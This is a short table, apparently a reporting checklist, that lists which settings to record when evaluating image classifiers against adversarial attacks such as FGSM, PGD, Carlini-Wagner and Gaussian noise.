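| All tests | Dataset, number of images and how the tester chose them, clean accuracy on those images, pixel scale, file format, library and version |
| All attacks | Norm, what the attacker knows about the model and its defence, whether the attack is targeted, whether the result is the worst for each image |
| FGSM | ε, loss |
| PGD | ε, number of steps, step size, random starts and restarts, loss |
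| Carlini-Wagner | Median distance, success rate, κ, how the search chose c, number of steps, learning rate, whether the tester rounded the images |
| Gaussian noise | σ, clipping, number of draws per image, whether the model trained on noise |
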